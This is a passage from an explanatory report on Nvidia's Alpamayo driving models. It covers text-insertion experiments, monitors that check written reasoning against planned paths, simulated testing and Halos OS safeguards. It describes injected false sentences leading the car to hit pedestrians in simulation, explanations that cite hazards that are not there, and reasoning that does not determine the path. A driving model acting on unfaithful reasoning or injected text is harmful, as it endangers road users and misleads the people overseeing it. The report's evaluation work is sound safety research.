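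In a real case given by Yu and colleagues, the text called for a nudge to the left around a trash bin. The car moved left as described, from 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Because the lane curved right, the path still ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading.

A car may also have finished its nudge and returned to the middle of the lane before the path ends. AutoVLA may score better partly because its stated manoeuvres are full turns, which are harder to misjudge. On another dataset, AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths typically ended about seven metres apart.

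Bends probably don't explain everything. Left and right bends should roughly cancel out over 155 scenes, yet the median endpoints of version 1.5's "left" and "right" paths were one centimetre apart. The gap should be much larger if the car usually moved to the side stated in the text and stayed there. Rescoring the same paths relative to the lane would largely settle the question.

Agreement between the text and the car's speed is also hard to measure. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo in CARLA, a simulator with computer-generated streets. They work at Uber AV Labs, part of Nvidia's partner in the robotaxi plan. When a stopped car blocked the lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, version 1.5's text agreed with its change in speed over only 13% of the distance. But the researchers attribute such low scores mainly to timing. The car had braked early and was already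 crawling while the text still called for slowing down.

Another model, ORION, scored 92% in the same situation. But when Nguyen and colleagues replaced ORION's text, the car did not respond sensibly to the new text's meaning. Instructions to stop for a pedestrian made it drive faster, and a long string of the word "depicts" slowed it down. ORION's text and speed had agreed because both depended on the same images, so a high matching rate is not evidence that the text controls the car.

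### What happens when researchers change the text

Version 1.5 did respond to the meaning of its text. Nguyen and colleagues replaced its explanation on empty roads with one of three sentences and changed nothing else. As a check, they also removed the model's own text and put it back, which left the path unchanged. The table shows the average change in the distance the model planned to cover over the next two seconds.

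| Inserted text | Version 1.5 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for a stationary car | −0.391 m | −0.066 m |
| Stop for a pedestrian | −0.346 m | −0.043 m |
| Accelerate because the road is clear | +0.083 m | +0.051 m |

A reduction of 39 centimetres over two seconds is slight, about the same as braking at 0.2 metres per second squared. The effect grew when the researchers inserted the sentence at every planning step and let the car follow the resulting plans. With the sentence about a stationary car inserted on an empty road, version 1.5 was 2.1 metres behind its normal position after two seconds and 20.1 metres behind after 5.9 seconds. A false sentence that lasts a tenth of a second would probably do little harm, but one that persists can bring the car almost to a halt.

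False text can also stop the car from braking. Nguyen and colleagues put an obstacle in the road and repeatedly inserted a sentence saying the road was clear and the car should accelerate. Without that sentence, version 1.5 stopped every time. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the centre of the lane in three of four. The sentence had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane. The text seems able to override faint visual evidence but not strong evidence.

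These effects may be smaller on real roads. CARLA's streets look different from the recordings Alpamayo learned from, which probably makes the model rely less on the images and more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their measured effects as upper limits.

Manalu and colleagues avoided this problem by editing the text on real recordings. They measured how far each edit moved the path, averaged over its whole length, and subtracted the effect of rewording the same text without changing its meaning.

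| Edit | Version 1.5 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model rewrites the decision to contradict the original | 0.64 m | 0.48 m |
| Fixed template negates the decision | 0.60 m | 0.10 m |
| Decision comes from another scene | 0.48 m | 0.07 m |
| Meaningless filler replaces the text | 0.10 m | 0.03 m |
| No text | 0.01 m | 0.22 m |

For comparison, blanking the cameras moved version 1.5's path by 3.28 metres. The edits that changed its decision had 14% to 19% of that effect, which Manalu and colleagues consider weak. That standard seems harsh, since blanking the cameras is about the most drastic change anyone could make. The rewritten decisions moved the end of the path by an average of 2.1 metres, which can be enough to make a car stop on a crosswalk instead of before it.

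The last row of the table shows that deleting version 1.5's explanation changed its planned path hardly any more than rewording the explanation did. In most scenes, then, the images and the car's recent motion probably determine the path already, and the text matters mainly when it contradicts them. This is consistent with Nvidia's finding that models trained to write explanations plan better paths, because the training could improve the planning even if the explanation adds little on the road.

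Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) went further in *CausalDriveBench*, calling the reasoning "ornamental". They based this conclusion on an experiment with four models, including version 1.5, on a single scene, separate from their test of 13 models on questions about driving scenes. In the scene, the car was accelerating through a green light. The researchers replaced the written reasoning with five alternatives, including an emergency stop and left and right turns, and version 1.5's path stayed the same each time.

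Part of this fits the other results, because removing the text also made no difference. But the new text didn't change the path even when the researchers hid the images and the car's past motion, which left the text as the only information about the scene. This is hard to reconcile with two larger experiments in which the same model did respond to new text. Chembu and colleagues don't describe checking that the new text reached the part of the model that plans the path, so the insertion may have failed.

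There is fairly good evidence that text about braking affects version 1.5, since it did so with both simulated and recorded images. R1 responded six to eight times less to the braking sentences. Reinforcement learning may account for the difference, but version 1.5 also had more training data, and nobody has tested the two changes separately.

Whether Alpamayo's written reasoning governs its steering is still an open question. Manalu and colleagues mixed changes of speed and direction in their edits and didn't report the two separately. Chembu and colleagues tested instructions to turn only in the doubtful one-scene experiment. A straightforward test would insert "nudge left" and "nudge right" into a few hundred recorded scenes and measure the car's movement within its lane.

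### Whether the stated causes are real

Manalu and colleagues erased from the video 157 objects that version 1.5 had cited in its explanations, then ran the model again. The new explanations no longer cited the missing objects, which is good evidence that the model bases the causes it gives on the images and doesn't just produce stock phrases.

The path didn't always change with the explanation. In one example, version 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the object erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle. The path stayed about the same, however. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

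The model can also misread the images. Of the 150 explanations that Yu and colleagues checked, 43 made a claim that the images didn't support. In one, the car was supposed to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. On a suburban route in CARLA, version 1.5 cited speed bumps and animals that didn't exist, and the car got stuck in all four attempts. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted the sentence about accelerating on a clear road, the car finished the route every time. The false explanations had probably helped to hold the car back, so an explanation can reveal why a car stopped even if it cites a hazard that isn't there.

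An object can also be present without being the reason for a decision. Chembu and colleagues tested this with 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would behave differently if a parked van weren't there. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, below the 45.8% expected from random guessing. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model from the same family as Alpamayo's backbone, answered 70.6% correctly.

Version 1.5 scored below chance, which suggests that it had trouble with the format as well as the reasoning, because the researchers marked answers wrong if they couldn't parse them. They suspect that Nvidia's consistency reward caused the poor performance by favouring explanations that suit typical paths. This is a guess, because they compared only three models trained with reinforcement learning and retrained none of them.

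Yu and colleagues also cite a human evaluation by Foutter and colleagues, including Nvidia's Marco Pavone. It found that reinforcement learning often improved the paths of Alpamayo models while their explanations stayed the same or got worse. So if a later version drives better, that would not be evidence that its explanations have improved.

Some driving models plan plausible paths while making little use of the images. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026), He, Lu and colleagues removed the camera image from Impromptu-VLA, a model with three billion parameters. Its average error against recorded drives rose by only 7%, from 0.311 to 0.333 metres, because a car's recent motion already predicts most of what it will do in the next three seconds. But in simulated near-crashes, where the model had to react to other vehicles,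 its safety score fell by 15%.

He and colleagues didn't test Alpamayo, which seems to depend far more on its cameras, judging by the 3.28-metre shift when the cameras went blank. Their result is mainly a warning about open-loop tests, in which a model could score well by planning a path close to the human driver's, even if the pedestrian mentioned in its reasoning had no effect on the plan.

### Using the text after a crash or before a launch

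Alpamayo's explanations would give crash investigators less certain evidence than the module logs the NTSB had after the Tempe crash. If an explanation mentions a cyclist, the model probably detected something in the images, though it may not have been a cyclist or in that position. An omission proves very little, since in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, version 1.5's explanations left out a pedestrian in the car's lane about a quarter of the time at distances of more than 10 metres.

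Investigators could learn more by rerunning the model, though they would need the exact version that was in the car. If the car had stored its images, motion history, original text and the random numbers it used, they could reproduce the plan, then change the text and see whether the path changed. Nguyen and colleagues found that putting the original text back gave exactly the same path, which suggests that this would work. Asking the model for a new explanation would not be a substitute, because the same video can produce different text on another run.

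Before a launch, engineers could search recorded drives for mismatches between the written reasoning and the path. Yu and colleagues built a monitor that uses a detailed map to work out how the path moves relative to the lane, then uses a language model to check whether that movement matches the text. The best version, using Claude Opus 5.5, caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised false alarms on 4 of the 74 matching pairs.

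Mismatches were a useful sign of danger. Of the 26 mismatched paths, 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. The monitor flagged all 7, but it also flagged 18 of the 91 safe paths. At that rate, if a car made ten plans a second and the monitor checked each one, it would raise about two false alarms a second, although alarms should be rarer in ordinary traffic than in scenes chosen for variety.

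With a smaller language model, waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88% but cut the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%. Speed is another obstacle. One large model took 3.75 seconds per check, while a specialised model called Jev 1.14 took about a tenth of a second but raised false alarms on 22 of the 74 matching pairs. For now, such monitors seem better suited to choosing recordings for people to review than to triggering the brakes.

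They also miss unsafe paths that match their explanations, and a faster or more accurate monitor would miss them too. If the text describes the road as clear and the car accelerates towards a pedestrian, the text and path agree. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, 5 matched their explanations, even though people had already screened out the unreliable explanations. Version 1.5's tendency to follow its text makes this kind of failure more likely, so a robotaxi also needs a way to detect obstacles that doesn't depend on the text.

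### The model in the car

None of these groups tested the link between text and path in Alpamayo 2 Super or in Alpamayo 2 Edge, the small model designed to run in the car. Distillation could weaken that link, because a student model may learn to imitate both the teacher's sentences and its paths well without its own path depending on its own sentence. Measuring average path error and grading the text would not reveal this.

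Alpamayo 2 Edge skips the explanation in scenes that seem routine, so the log may also contain no explanation for the seconds before a crash, when investigators would most want one.

Outside researchers have examined the internals of Alpamayo 2 Edge, so they could probably repeat the text-insertion experiments on it. The results would be useful for Uber's fleet only if its cars use that model, which Nvidia hasn't confirmed. Nguyen and colleagues have encouraged model developers to run their tests on footage like the training recordings. Nvidia has the recordings and the model, and Uber employs the people who designed the tests.

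## Simulated testing with NuRec, AlpaSim and AlpaGym

An open-loop test starts every plan from where the human driver put the car, so the model's mistakes don't affect later plans. In a closed-loop test, the plan moves the car, so a small mistake changes what the cameras record next. If nothing corrects it, a car heading 1 degree off line will be 3.5 metres to one side after 200 metres, about the width of a lane. A good model will usually steer back, but recordings of competent drivers contain few examples of a car sitting crooked in its lane. A model trained on those recordings learns little about recovering, so one mistake makes the next more likely.

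*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared how well four driving models plan turns at junctions with how well they drive them. On NAVSIM, a widely used open-loop benchmark that scores four-second plans, the models produced good plans for 86% to 95% of turns. When they drove the car themselves in three simulators, they passed only 9% to 68% of turns, even under a more lenient rule. *LaWanle* also compared plans that one of the models, garage, made inside junctions. Two seconds ahead, the plan was more than a metre off the human's path in 2% to 3% of frames when the car was on that path, and in 12% when garage had driven the car there itself.

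The models seem to be sensitive mainly to the car's heading. Rotating the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to a junction made another model, WA-JEPA, fail 14 of 44 turns it had otherwise passed. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways had almost no effect on any model tested.

### Rebuilding a recorded street

A closed-loop test based on real streets needs camera images from positions where no camera has been. Nvidia produces them with NuRec, which turns a recorded drive into a 3D scene. According to Rubloff's *NVIDIA Unveils AlpaSim at CES*, NuRec uses a variant of Gaussian splatting, a method that builds a scene from a very large number of soft, coloured blobs.

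The input is video from a car's cameras, the car's position at every moment and, usually, lidar measurements. Each blob, or Gaussian, has a position, a size and shape, a colour and an opacity, and it fades towards its edges. Fitting starts with a rough set of Gaussians. The software renders the scene from the position of one of the car's cameras, compares the result with the real image, and adjusts the Gaussians to reduce the difference. It repeats this across the whole recording. Once the fit is good, the software can place a virtual camera somewhere new, such as half a metre to the left, and render what it would have recorded.

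To colour one pixel, the renderer goes through the Gaussians that overlap it, from nearest to farthest:

C = Σᵢ cᵢ αᵢ (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the colour of Gaussian i and αᵢ is its opacity at that pixel. The brackets give the share of light that the nearer Gaussians let through. The opacity falls off with distance from the Gaussian's centre:

αᵢ = oᵢ × exp(−dᵢ²/2)

where oᵢ is the opacity at the centre and dᵢ is the pixel's distance from it, measured in widths of the Gaussian.

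Suppose a pixel shows an orange traffic cone in front of a grey road, with one Gaussian for each. The cone's colour is (255, 120, 0) in red, green and blue, and its opacity at the pixel is 0.6. The road's colour is (100, 100, 100) and its opacity is 0.9. The cone contributes 0.6 of its colour and lets 0.4 of the light through, so the road contributes 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 of its own. The red value is 0.6 × 255 + 0.36 × 100 = 189, and the full colour is (189, 108, 36), a dull orange. If the camera moves to a view that nobody recorded, where the same pixel is two widths from the cone's centre, the cone's opacity there drops to 0.08 and the road's share rises to 0.83. The scene still gives the pixel a sensible colour, (103, 92, 83), which is nearly road grey.

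The method works less well far from the recorded path. The recording car stayed in its lane, so its cameras photographed everything from roughly one line. Fitting only makes the Gaussians look right from that line, and from elsewhere they can look like streaks or fog. The recordings don't constrain surfaces that no camera saw, such as the far side of a parked van. The images therefore tend to get worse as the model's driving gets worse, which makes it hard to tell whether a bad plan came from the model or from the rendering.

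Moving objects are also difficult. The software has to separate a passing car from the street and move it along its own track, although the cameras may have recorded it only from behind. A walking pedestrian changes shape from frame to frame. Errors in the recorded positions, for instance from drifting satellite navigation, produce double images of objects, known as ghosting. Nvidia's *Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* describes how the Chinese carmaker Li Auto reduces ghosting by correcting the car's positions and camera alignment, and by letting the tracks of other vehicles shift slightly during fitting.

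Nvidia has published more than 1,500 of these scenes. Each is about 20 seconds long and comes with a road map and a mesh of the ground surface. *OpenLongTail* (2026) explains that the simulator uses the mesh and map as solid geometry for checking collisions and road edges, and uses the Gaussians only to produce the images.

### One tenth of a second in AlpaSim

AlpaSim, Nvidia's open simulator, runs the driving model inside these scenes. At each step, it renders the images the car's cameras would capture from its current position. The driving model takes these images, along with the car's motion and route, and returns a planned path. A controller calculates the steering and acceleration needed to follow it, and a physics model moves the car. The other road users also move, and the cycle repeats. At ten decisions a second, a 20-second scene takes 200 cycles.

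These parts run as separate programs, so the driving model can work on one scene while the renderer draws another. Users can run the same scene many times from the same start and get different drives. They can also add an artificial delay, which would be a good way to test how a car drives when its computer takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to produce a plan.

In most published AlpaSim tests, the other road users replay their recorded movements and do not react to the simulated car. If it brakes harder than the human driver did, the car behind may hit it. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave their model's car the human driver's exact stopping and waiting times, but this didn't measurably improve the score, partly because a car that set off slightly late was hit by the replayed car behind it. The opposite error is also possible, since a replayed driver may go through a gap that a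 real one would have given up.

### Learning from simulated drives

Nvidia's AlpaGym uses the same loop for training and currently supports only Alpamayo 1.5. Its reinforcement learning works much like that in the *Alpamayo-R1* paper, except that software scores complete drives through a scene instead of single plans. The score therefore reflects what happens after the car has followed a long series of plans.

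Nvidia suggests starting with a simple reward:

reward = progress − 10 × collision − 5 × off-road − 0.01 × distance from the human's path

If progress is the share of the route completed, a car that finishes safely scores about 1, one that stops halfway scores about 0.5, and one that crashes near the end scores about −9. Finishing instead of stopping halfway adds 0.5 and a collision subtracts 10, so the model would score higher on average by finishing even with a collision risk of almost 5%, which is far too high for a taxi. Nvidia offers the formula as a first step and expects developers to add terms for the failures they find, but it shows how much the model's behavior depends on the weights set in a short file.

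Nvidia has also released simulated drivers for AlpaGym that react to the car, according to its *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. They should make training more realistic than replayed traffic does, if they behave like real drivers.

Nvidia's training guide contains no before-and-after driving results, so the best evidence that this kind of training works comes from an outside study by Gao and colleagues. They retrained 5% of the parameters of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program that keeps a car in its lane but can't turn at junctions. Training on human recordings raised its pass rate on AlpaSim turns from 19% to 51%, and training on its own simulated drives then raised it to 76%. Their method differed from AlpaGym's in that software with access to the map worked out how the car should return to its course from wherever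 it had strayed. Over both stages, pass rates also rose in two simulators where the model had never trained, from 11% to 56% in one and from 3% to 47% in the other.

### Scenes nobody recorded

NuRec can only reconstruct streets that someone has driven, in the weather at the time. For other situations Nvidia has Cosmos-Dreams, a neural network it called OmniDreams until 2026. The network generates driving video frame by frame, in real time, from the previous frames, the state of the simulation and the car's latest action. Nvidia trained it on 21,000 hours of driving scenarios and has connected it to AlpaSim, with Alpamayo 1 as the driver. Nvidia's *Autonomous Vehicle Simulation and Validation* describes using it to vary weather and lighting and to produce rare situations.

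Engineers have no recording to check a generated snowstorm against. If the network generates a pedestrian who vanishes while passing behind a lamp post, the driving model may fail because of something that could not happen on a real street. It may also pass because the generated pedestrians behave more predictably than real ones. Cosmos-Dreams is probably more useful for finding possible weaknesses, which engineers can then investigate, than for estimating how often a car would crash.

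### What Nvidia's closed-loop scores measure

For the *Alpamayo-R1* paper, Nvidia's researchers compared the model that writes explanations with one that only plans paths. They chose 75 difficult 20-second scenes with a lot of interaction between road users. The other road users repeated their recorded movements, and neither model received a route. A run ended when the car left the road or had a close encounter with another road user. The AlpaSim score is the average distance in kilometres between these events.

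| | Path only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with an off-road event | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Scenes with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| AlpaSim score | 0.38 ± 0.04 km | 0.50 ± 0.08 km |
| AlpaSim score, at-fault encounters only | 0.86 ± 0.11 km | 0.87 ± 0.18 km |

Off-road events fell by 35% and close encounters by 25%. Nvidia's fact sheet gives 35% as the reduction in close encounters, which is wrong according to the paper's figures. The error matters because the evidence on close encounters is so weak. They fell from 4% to 3% of the 75 scenes, or from three scenes to about two. Off-road events fell from about 13 scenes to 8, which is stronger evidence but still comes from a small sample. The at-fault score, which excludes encounters such as being hit from behind, hardly changed.

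*Alpamayo-R1* also excludes events in which the car was more than 4 metres from the recorded path, because the images there might be unreliable. The reason is fair, but the exclusion may leave some of the worst driving out of the results.

In a second experiment in the paper, two models differed much more in AlpaSim than in the open-loop test. The model that used flow matching had only 5% less path error in the open-loop test than the model that wrote each path as six tokens, but its at-fault score in AlpaSim was more than twice as high (1.27 ± 0.34 km against 0.59 ± 0.17 km).

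For the released models, Nvidia reports AlpaSim scores over a larger set of 913 scenes:

| Model | AlpaSim score |
|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | 0.73 km |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.37 ± 0.10 km |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 1.50 ± 0.13 km |

Version 1.5 went almost twice as far between events as version 1, probably helped by its route instructions and reinforcement learning. The difference between 1.5 and 2 Super is too small, given the margins of error, to support much confidence, so tripling the model's size may have improved its driving only slightly. Nvidia doesn't specify whether these scores count all close encounters or only at-fault ones. In the 75-scene test, counting only at-fault encounters raised the result from 0.50 to 0.87 km.

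At 36 km/h a car covers 200 metres in a 20-second scene, so 1.5 km between events means about one event in every seven or eight scenes. This rate applies to the simulation and not to real streets, where four events in a 6 km taxi ride would keep any company from putting the car on the road, even with a safety operator. In the simulation, an event may be a wheel over the road's edge or a near miss, other road users don't make room for the car, and Alpamayo drives without the radar, lidar or separate braking software that a robotaxi would have.

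The score is also lenient because it counts only off-road events and close encounters, so a car could run a red light at a clear junction without losing points. A 20-second scene also can't show whether a car gets stuck for ten minutes outside a stadium. The scores are useful for comparing versions of a model on the same scenes, but nobody has published a way to convert them into crashes per million kilometres.

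### Tests by other groups

Gao and colleagues included Alpamayo 1.5 in their test of turns and ran it in AlpaSim and two other simulators that use reconstructions of real streets, Odyssey and HUGSIM. A replay of the human driver's path roughly indicates what performance was possible.

| Share of turns passed | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| garage | 54% | 41% | 51% |
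| Gao and colleagues' model | 76% | 56% | 47% |
| Replayed human drive | 100% | 89% | 88% |

Alpamayo did much better in AlpaSim, Nvidia's simulator, than in the others. Its most common failure in AlpaSim and HUGSIM was stalling, which ended 16% and 30% of turns respectively. In Odyssey, it often failed before reaching the junction. The researchers checked several possible explanations for the failures they studied, including rendering flaws and late route instructions, but none accounted for them.

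Other models also had an advantage in the simulator they were developed on. The three models developed on AlpaSim passed 54% to 76% of its turns, while the other four passed at most 19%. The researchers developed one of the three themselves, so they had some interest in the comparison. A model may adapt to the look of one simulator's images, or its developers may keep whichever version scores best there. If a score doesn't carry over between simulators built from the same kind of recordings, there's little reason to assume it carries over to real streets.

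Nvidia also ran a public competition with KE:SAI and HKU. According to Nvidia's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), one track used scenes from nine countries, including the United States, Germany and Japan, and closed on 31 October. The other used nuPlan, an established set of driving recordings, and closed on 16 November. Nvidia planned to present the results at the NeurIPS 2026 conference. Gao and colleagues placed third on the private leaderboard of the nine-country track with Lao Siji, their retrained version of openpilot.

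The rules were stricter than those in the *Alpamayo-R1* paper. A car scored zero for an at-fault collision, for leaving the road, or for straying 4 metres or more from its route. Otherwise its score depended on how far it got compared with the human. On a practice set of 433 scenes with these rules, the ranking was almost the reverse of the open-loop one:

| Model | NAVSIM, open loop (out of 100) | AlpaSim, closed loop (out of 1) |
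|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.35 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.33 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.19 |
| garage | 88.6 | 0.77 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.91 |

The two models at the bottom of the table had trained in AlpaSim and the others hadn't, so the results partly reflect familiarity with the simulator. Even so, a developer who chose the model with the best open-loop score would have got one that failed half of the simulated drives.

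Several teams found that their neural networks needed help with braking. In Lao Siji, a hand-written rule limits the car's speed according to the estimated distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. Without the rule, at-fault front collisions rose from 15 scenes to 76, and none of the team's changes to training affected them as much. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) reports that its model lost most of its points by hitting slow or stationary vehicles, and adds a separate detector that triggers the brakes. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AXE*, had their model choose among 8,192 ready-made paths and penalised those that would hit a detected object or leave the road. They also warn that their planner can drive through a red light, because they never trained it on traffic signals.

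The simulator also needed corrections. During the competition, Nvidia found that some scenes registered violations even when the car followed the human driver's recorded path, that off-road checks were switched off in the nuPlan track, and that cars were wrongly failing for leaving their route. It fixed the route error in October and rescored every entry. Outsiders could report such faults because the code is open, whereas a company that tests its robotaxis in a private simulator has to find them all itself.

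### From simulation to the road

*Alpamayo-R1* concludes from its road test that improvements in simulation carry over to real driving, but it describes driving only the model with explanations. To support that conclusion, Nvidia's researchers would also have had to drive the path-only model on the same streets and find that it did worse.

*Sim2Val* (2025), also from Nvidia, takes a more careful approach and uses simulation to get more out of a limited number of real drives. Engineers drive some routes for real and simulate the same routes, then simulate many more. The estimate is

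real rate = R + β(S_all − S_paired)

where R is the average from the real drives, S_paired is the average from their simulated copies, S_all is the average from all the simulated drives, and β reflects how closely the simulated and real results move together.

For example, suppose test cars brake hard 3 times per 100 km on the real routes and 4 times in simulations of the same routes. Across the much larger simulated set, the rate is 5. The real routes were evidently easier than average, so the estimate should go up. If β is 0.7, it becomes 3 + 0.7 × (5 − 4) = 3.7. The simulator overstates the rate of hard braking here, but it's still useful because its rate is higher on harder routes.

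Nvidia reports that using AlpaSim in this way reduced the variance of important real-world measurements by up to 83%. In the basic version of the method, with a very large simulated set, the reduction equals the square of the correlation between simulated and real results, so an 83% reduction implies a correlation of about 0.91. That reduction makes the estimate as precise as one from nearly six times as many real drives. The 83% figure is the best case, and the correlation has to be measured again when the software, the car or the city changes.

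Engineers also can't learn much from this method about events that never occur in the real drives. A few thousand kilometres will include plenty of hard braking but probably no serious crashes, so there would be no real crashes to pair with the simulated ones. For Uber's service, the drives with safety operators in Los Angeles and San Francisco could provide real examples of common events to pair with simulated ones.

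## Halos OS and the case that the car is safe

A company that wants to remove the driver from a car has to argue that the car is safe enough without one. Engineers call the written argument a safety case. It breaks the claim "this car is safe" into smaller ones, such as "the car detects cyclists at night", and gives evidence for each. Simulated drives can supply some evidence, within the limits of the simulator. For the rest, Nvidia relies on software in the car that should catch the driving model's mistakes, on outside assessors and on real driving.

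In March 2025 Nvidia gave the name Halos to all its safety work on automated cars, from chips to testing. Halos OS is the part that runs in the car, and Nvidia announced it on the same day as the Uber plan.

### The three layers

The bottom layer, Halos Core, is the next generation of DriveOS, Nvidia's operating system for cars. Nvidia said in June 2026 that it includes a hypervisor, which divides one computer into isolated compartments. If the program that runs the passenger's screen crashes, for example, the hypervisor should stop it from taking memory or processing time from the program that controls the brakes.

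Halos SDK, the middle layer, connects the driving software to the car's hardware. It converts the data from each sensor into a common format, so a carmaker can change its lidar supplier without Nvidia rewriting the driving software. It also standardizes the connection to the rest of the vehicle. This should help if Uber's fleet includes cars from several manufacturers. The layer also has a scheduler that runs each program at predictable times, so a slow driving model can't delay a collision check. A data recorder could save the images and text that investigators would need to rerun the model after a crash.

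The top layer, Halos Applications, contains rule-based functions whose behaviour engineers can analyse in advance. One function tracks the objects around the car. Others make up a conventional active-safety system, with automatic emergency braking, lane departure warning, blind spot monitoring and collision warning. Several of these only alert a driver, so the braking matters most in a robotaxi. Nvidia also lists evasive steering among the active-safety features of DRIVE AV.

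### When the model plans a dangerous path

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, and Alpamayo misjudges the scene and plans to continue at 50 km/h.

A second, "classical" driving system runs alongside Alpamayo and also plans a path, in steps that can be traced. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described it in a January keynote, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*. A program he called a "policy and safety evaluator" chooses between the two. If it is confident that Alpamayo can handle the situation, Alpamayo drives. Otherwise the classical system takes over, and in this example it would brake for the pedestrian.

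Huang's reason for building both was that, with a model trained end to end, "nobody knows until you drive it forever that it's going to be perfectly safe".

The classical system also has better information about some hazards. The published Alpamayo models use only cameras, whereas Nvidia's safety report describes classical software that combines cameras, radar, lidar and ultrasonic sensors and tracks objects over many frames. If low sun washes out the camera image, radar may still detect a pedestrian.

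If the evaluator wrongly leaves Alpamayo in charge, the active-safety system should still detect the coming collision and brake or steer away. If the car has a fault or can no longer drive safely, it should stop safely. In the safety report's example, heavy rain affects the sensors and the system hands control to the driver, which isn't possible in a robotaxi. Nvidia has described these protections separately, so the order in which they would act in Uber's cars is partly an inference.

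The evaluator is probably the weakest point. Huang didn't explain how it measures confidence, and a neural network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. The evaluator also has to choose between the two systems in the situations Alpamayo is supposed to handle better. When a road worker holds up a stop sign under a green light, Alpamayo may correctly plan to stop while the classical system plans to go. An evaluator that rates Alpamayo as unreliable in unusual scenes would pick the wrong plan.

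The two systems can also fail together. Both depend on the cameras to read traffic lights. If both misread a red light, emergency braking would not help, because it reacts to objects and the junction may be empty until another car arrives at speed. The classical system also uses machine learning. Nvidia's safety report mentions more than 20 neural networks running at once in its conventional software, and they could make some of the same mistakes as Alpamayo if both were trained on similar recordings.

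A car braking hard from 50 km/h on a dry road needs about 12 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 8 metres ahead, braking will only reduce the force of the impact. The car can avoid the collision only by slowing down before it reaches the van, and that depends on the software driving the car.

Making the brakes more sensitive would create another danger, because braking for a false alarm on a fast road can cause a rear-end crash. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, suggests an example target for driver-assistance systems of at most one false emergency braking at high speed per 10,000 hours. It doesn't report whether Nvidia's software meets that target.

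Euro NCAP, an independent European programme that rates new cars, provides evidence about the braking. According to Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which uses DRIVE AV, got the highest overall score of the 49 models the programme tested in 2025. Two of the programme's four categories cover crash-prevention technology, including automatic emergency braking, but the overall score also reflects how well the car protects people in a crash.

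The rating shows that the active-safety system can work in a real car, but it applies to a car with a human driver. It doesn't measure how often the system fails in ordinary traffic, or how well the evaluator chooses between the two driving systems. The CLA also uses two of Nvidia's older Orin computers, not the Thor computers in Hyperion 10.

### Three kinds of danger

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has separate documents for different ways an automated car can become dangerous.

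ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a chip that corrupts a camera image or a program that freezes. Engineers grade each hazard from A to D, with D the strictest. The grade, called an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation comes up and how well a driver could control it. Removing the driver tends to raise the grade, because nobody is left to control the car if the steering fails.

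ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. The Tempe crash is an example. The car's sensors worked, but its software misjudged what they detected, so replacing every chip in the car with an ASIL D one would not have prevented the crash.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers problems specific to machine learning. For example, a model may fail to detect wheelchair users because its training recordings included few of them, or it may lose an ability when engineers distil it into a smaller model. Developers therefore have to manage the data and the training as well as the finished program. Nvidia offers Alpamayo's written explanations as support for meeting this standard, but these are of limited value because the path the model plans doesn't always follow from its explanation.

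The same accident could fall under any of the three, so a developer needs evidence on all of them. If a car fails to stop for a pedestrian, the cause could be a dead camera, glare that the designers hadn't allowed for, or a gap in the training data.

### Who has certified what

Nvidia's certificates and assessments come mainly from TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, two German companies that test and certify products. The table combines the list in Nvidia's safety report with a later assessment that Topan and colleagues describe.

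| What was assessed | Standard or rules | Assessor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveOS 6.0 | ISO 26262 | TÜV SÜD | Certified to ASIL D |
| Nvidia's core development processes | ISO 26262 | TÜV SÜD | Certified to ASIL D |
| Orin chip | ISO 26262 | TÜV SÜD | ASIL D for design errors, ASIL B for random faults |
| Orin circuit board and combined system | ISO 26262 | TÜV SÜD | Concept meets ASIL D |
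| Engineering processes for chips, platforms and software | ISO 21434, on cybersecurity | TÜV SÜD | Certified |
| DRIVE AV | United Nations rules on complex electronic systems | TÜV Rheinland | Completed assessment |
| Safety planning and test strategy for the Level 4 system | ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | TÜV Rheinland | Completed assessment |

Several of these are narrower than they sound. The Orin chip has a lower grade for random faults, such as a part wearing out, than for design errors, which every copy of the chip would share. The board and the combined system passed a concept assessment, which comes before an assessment of the finished product.

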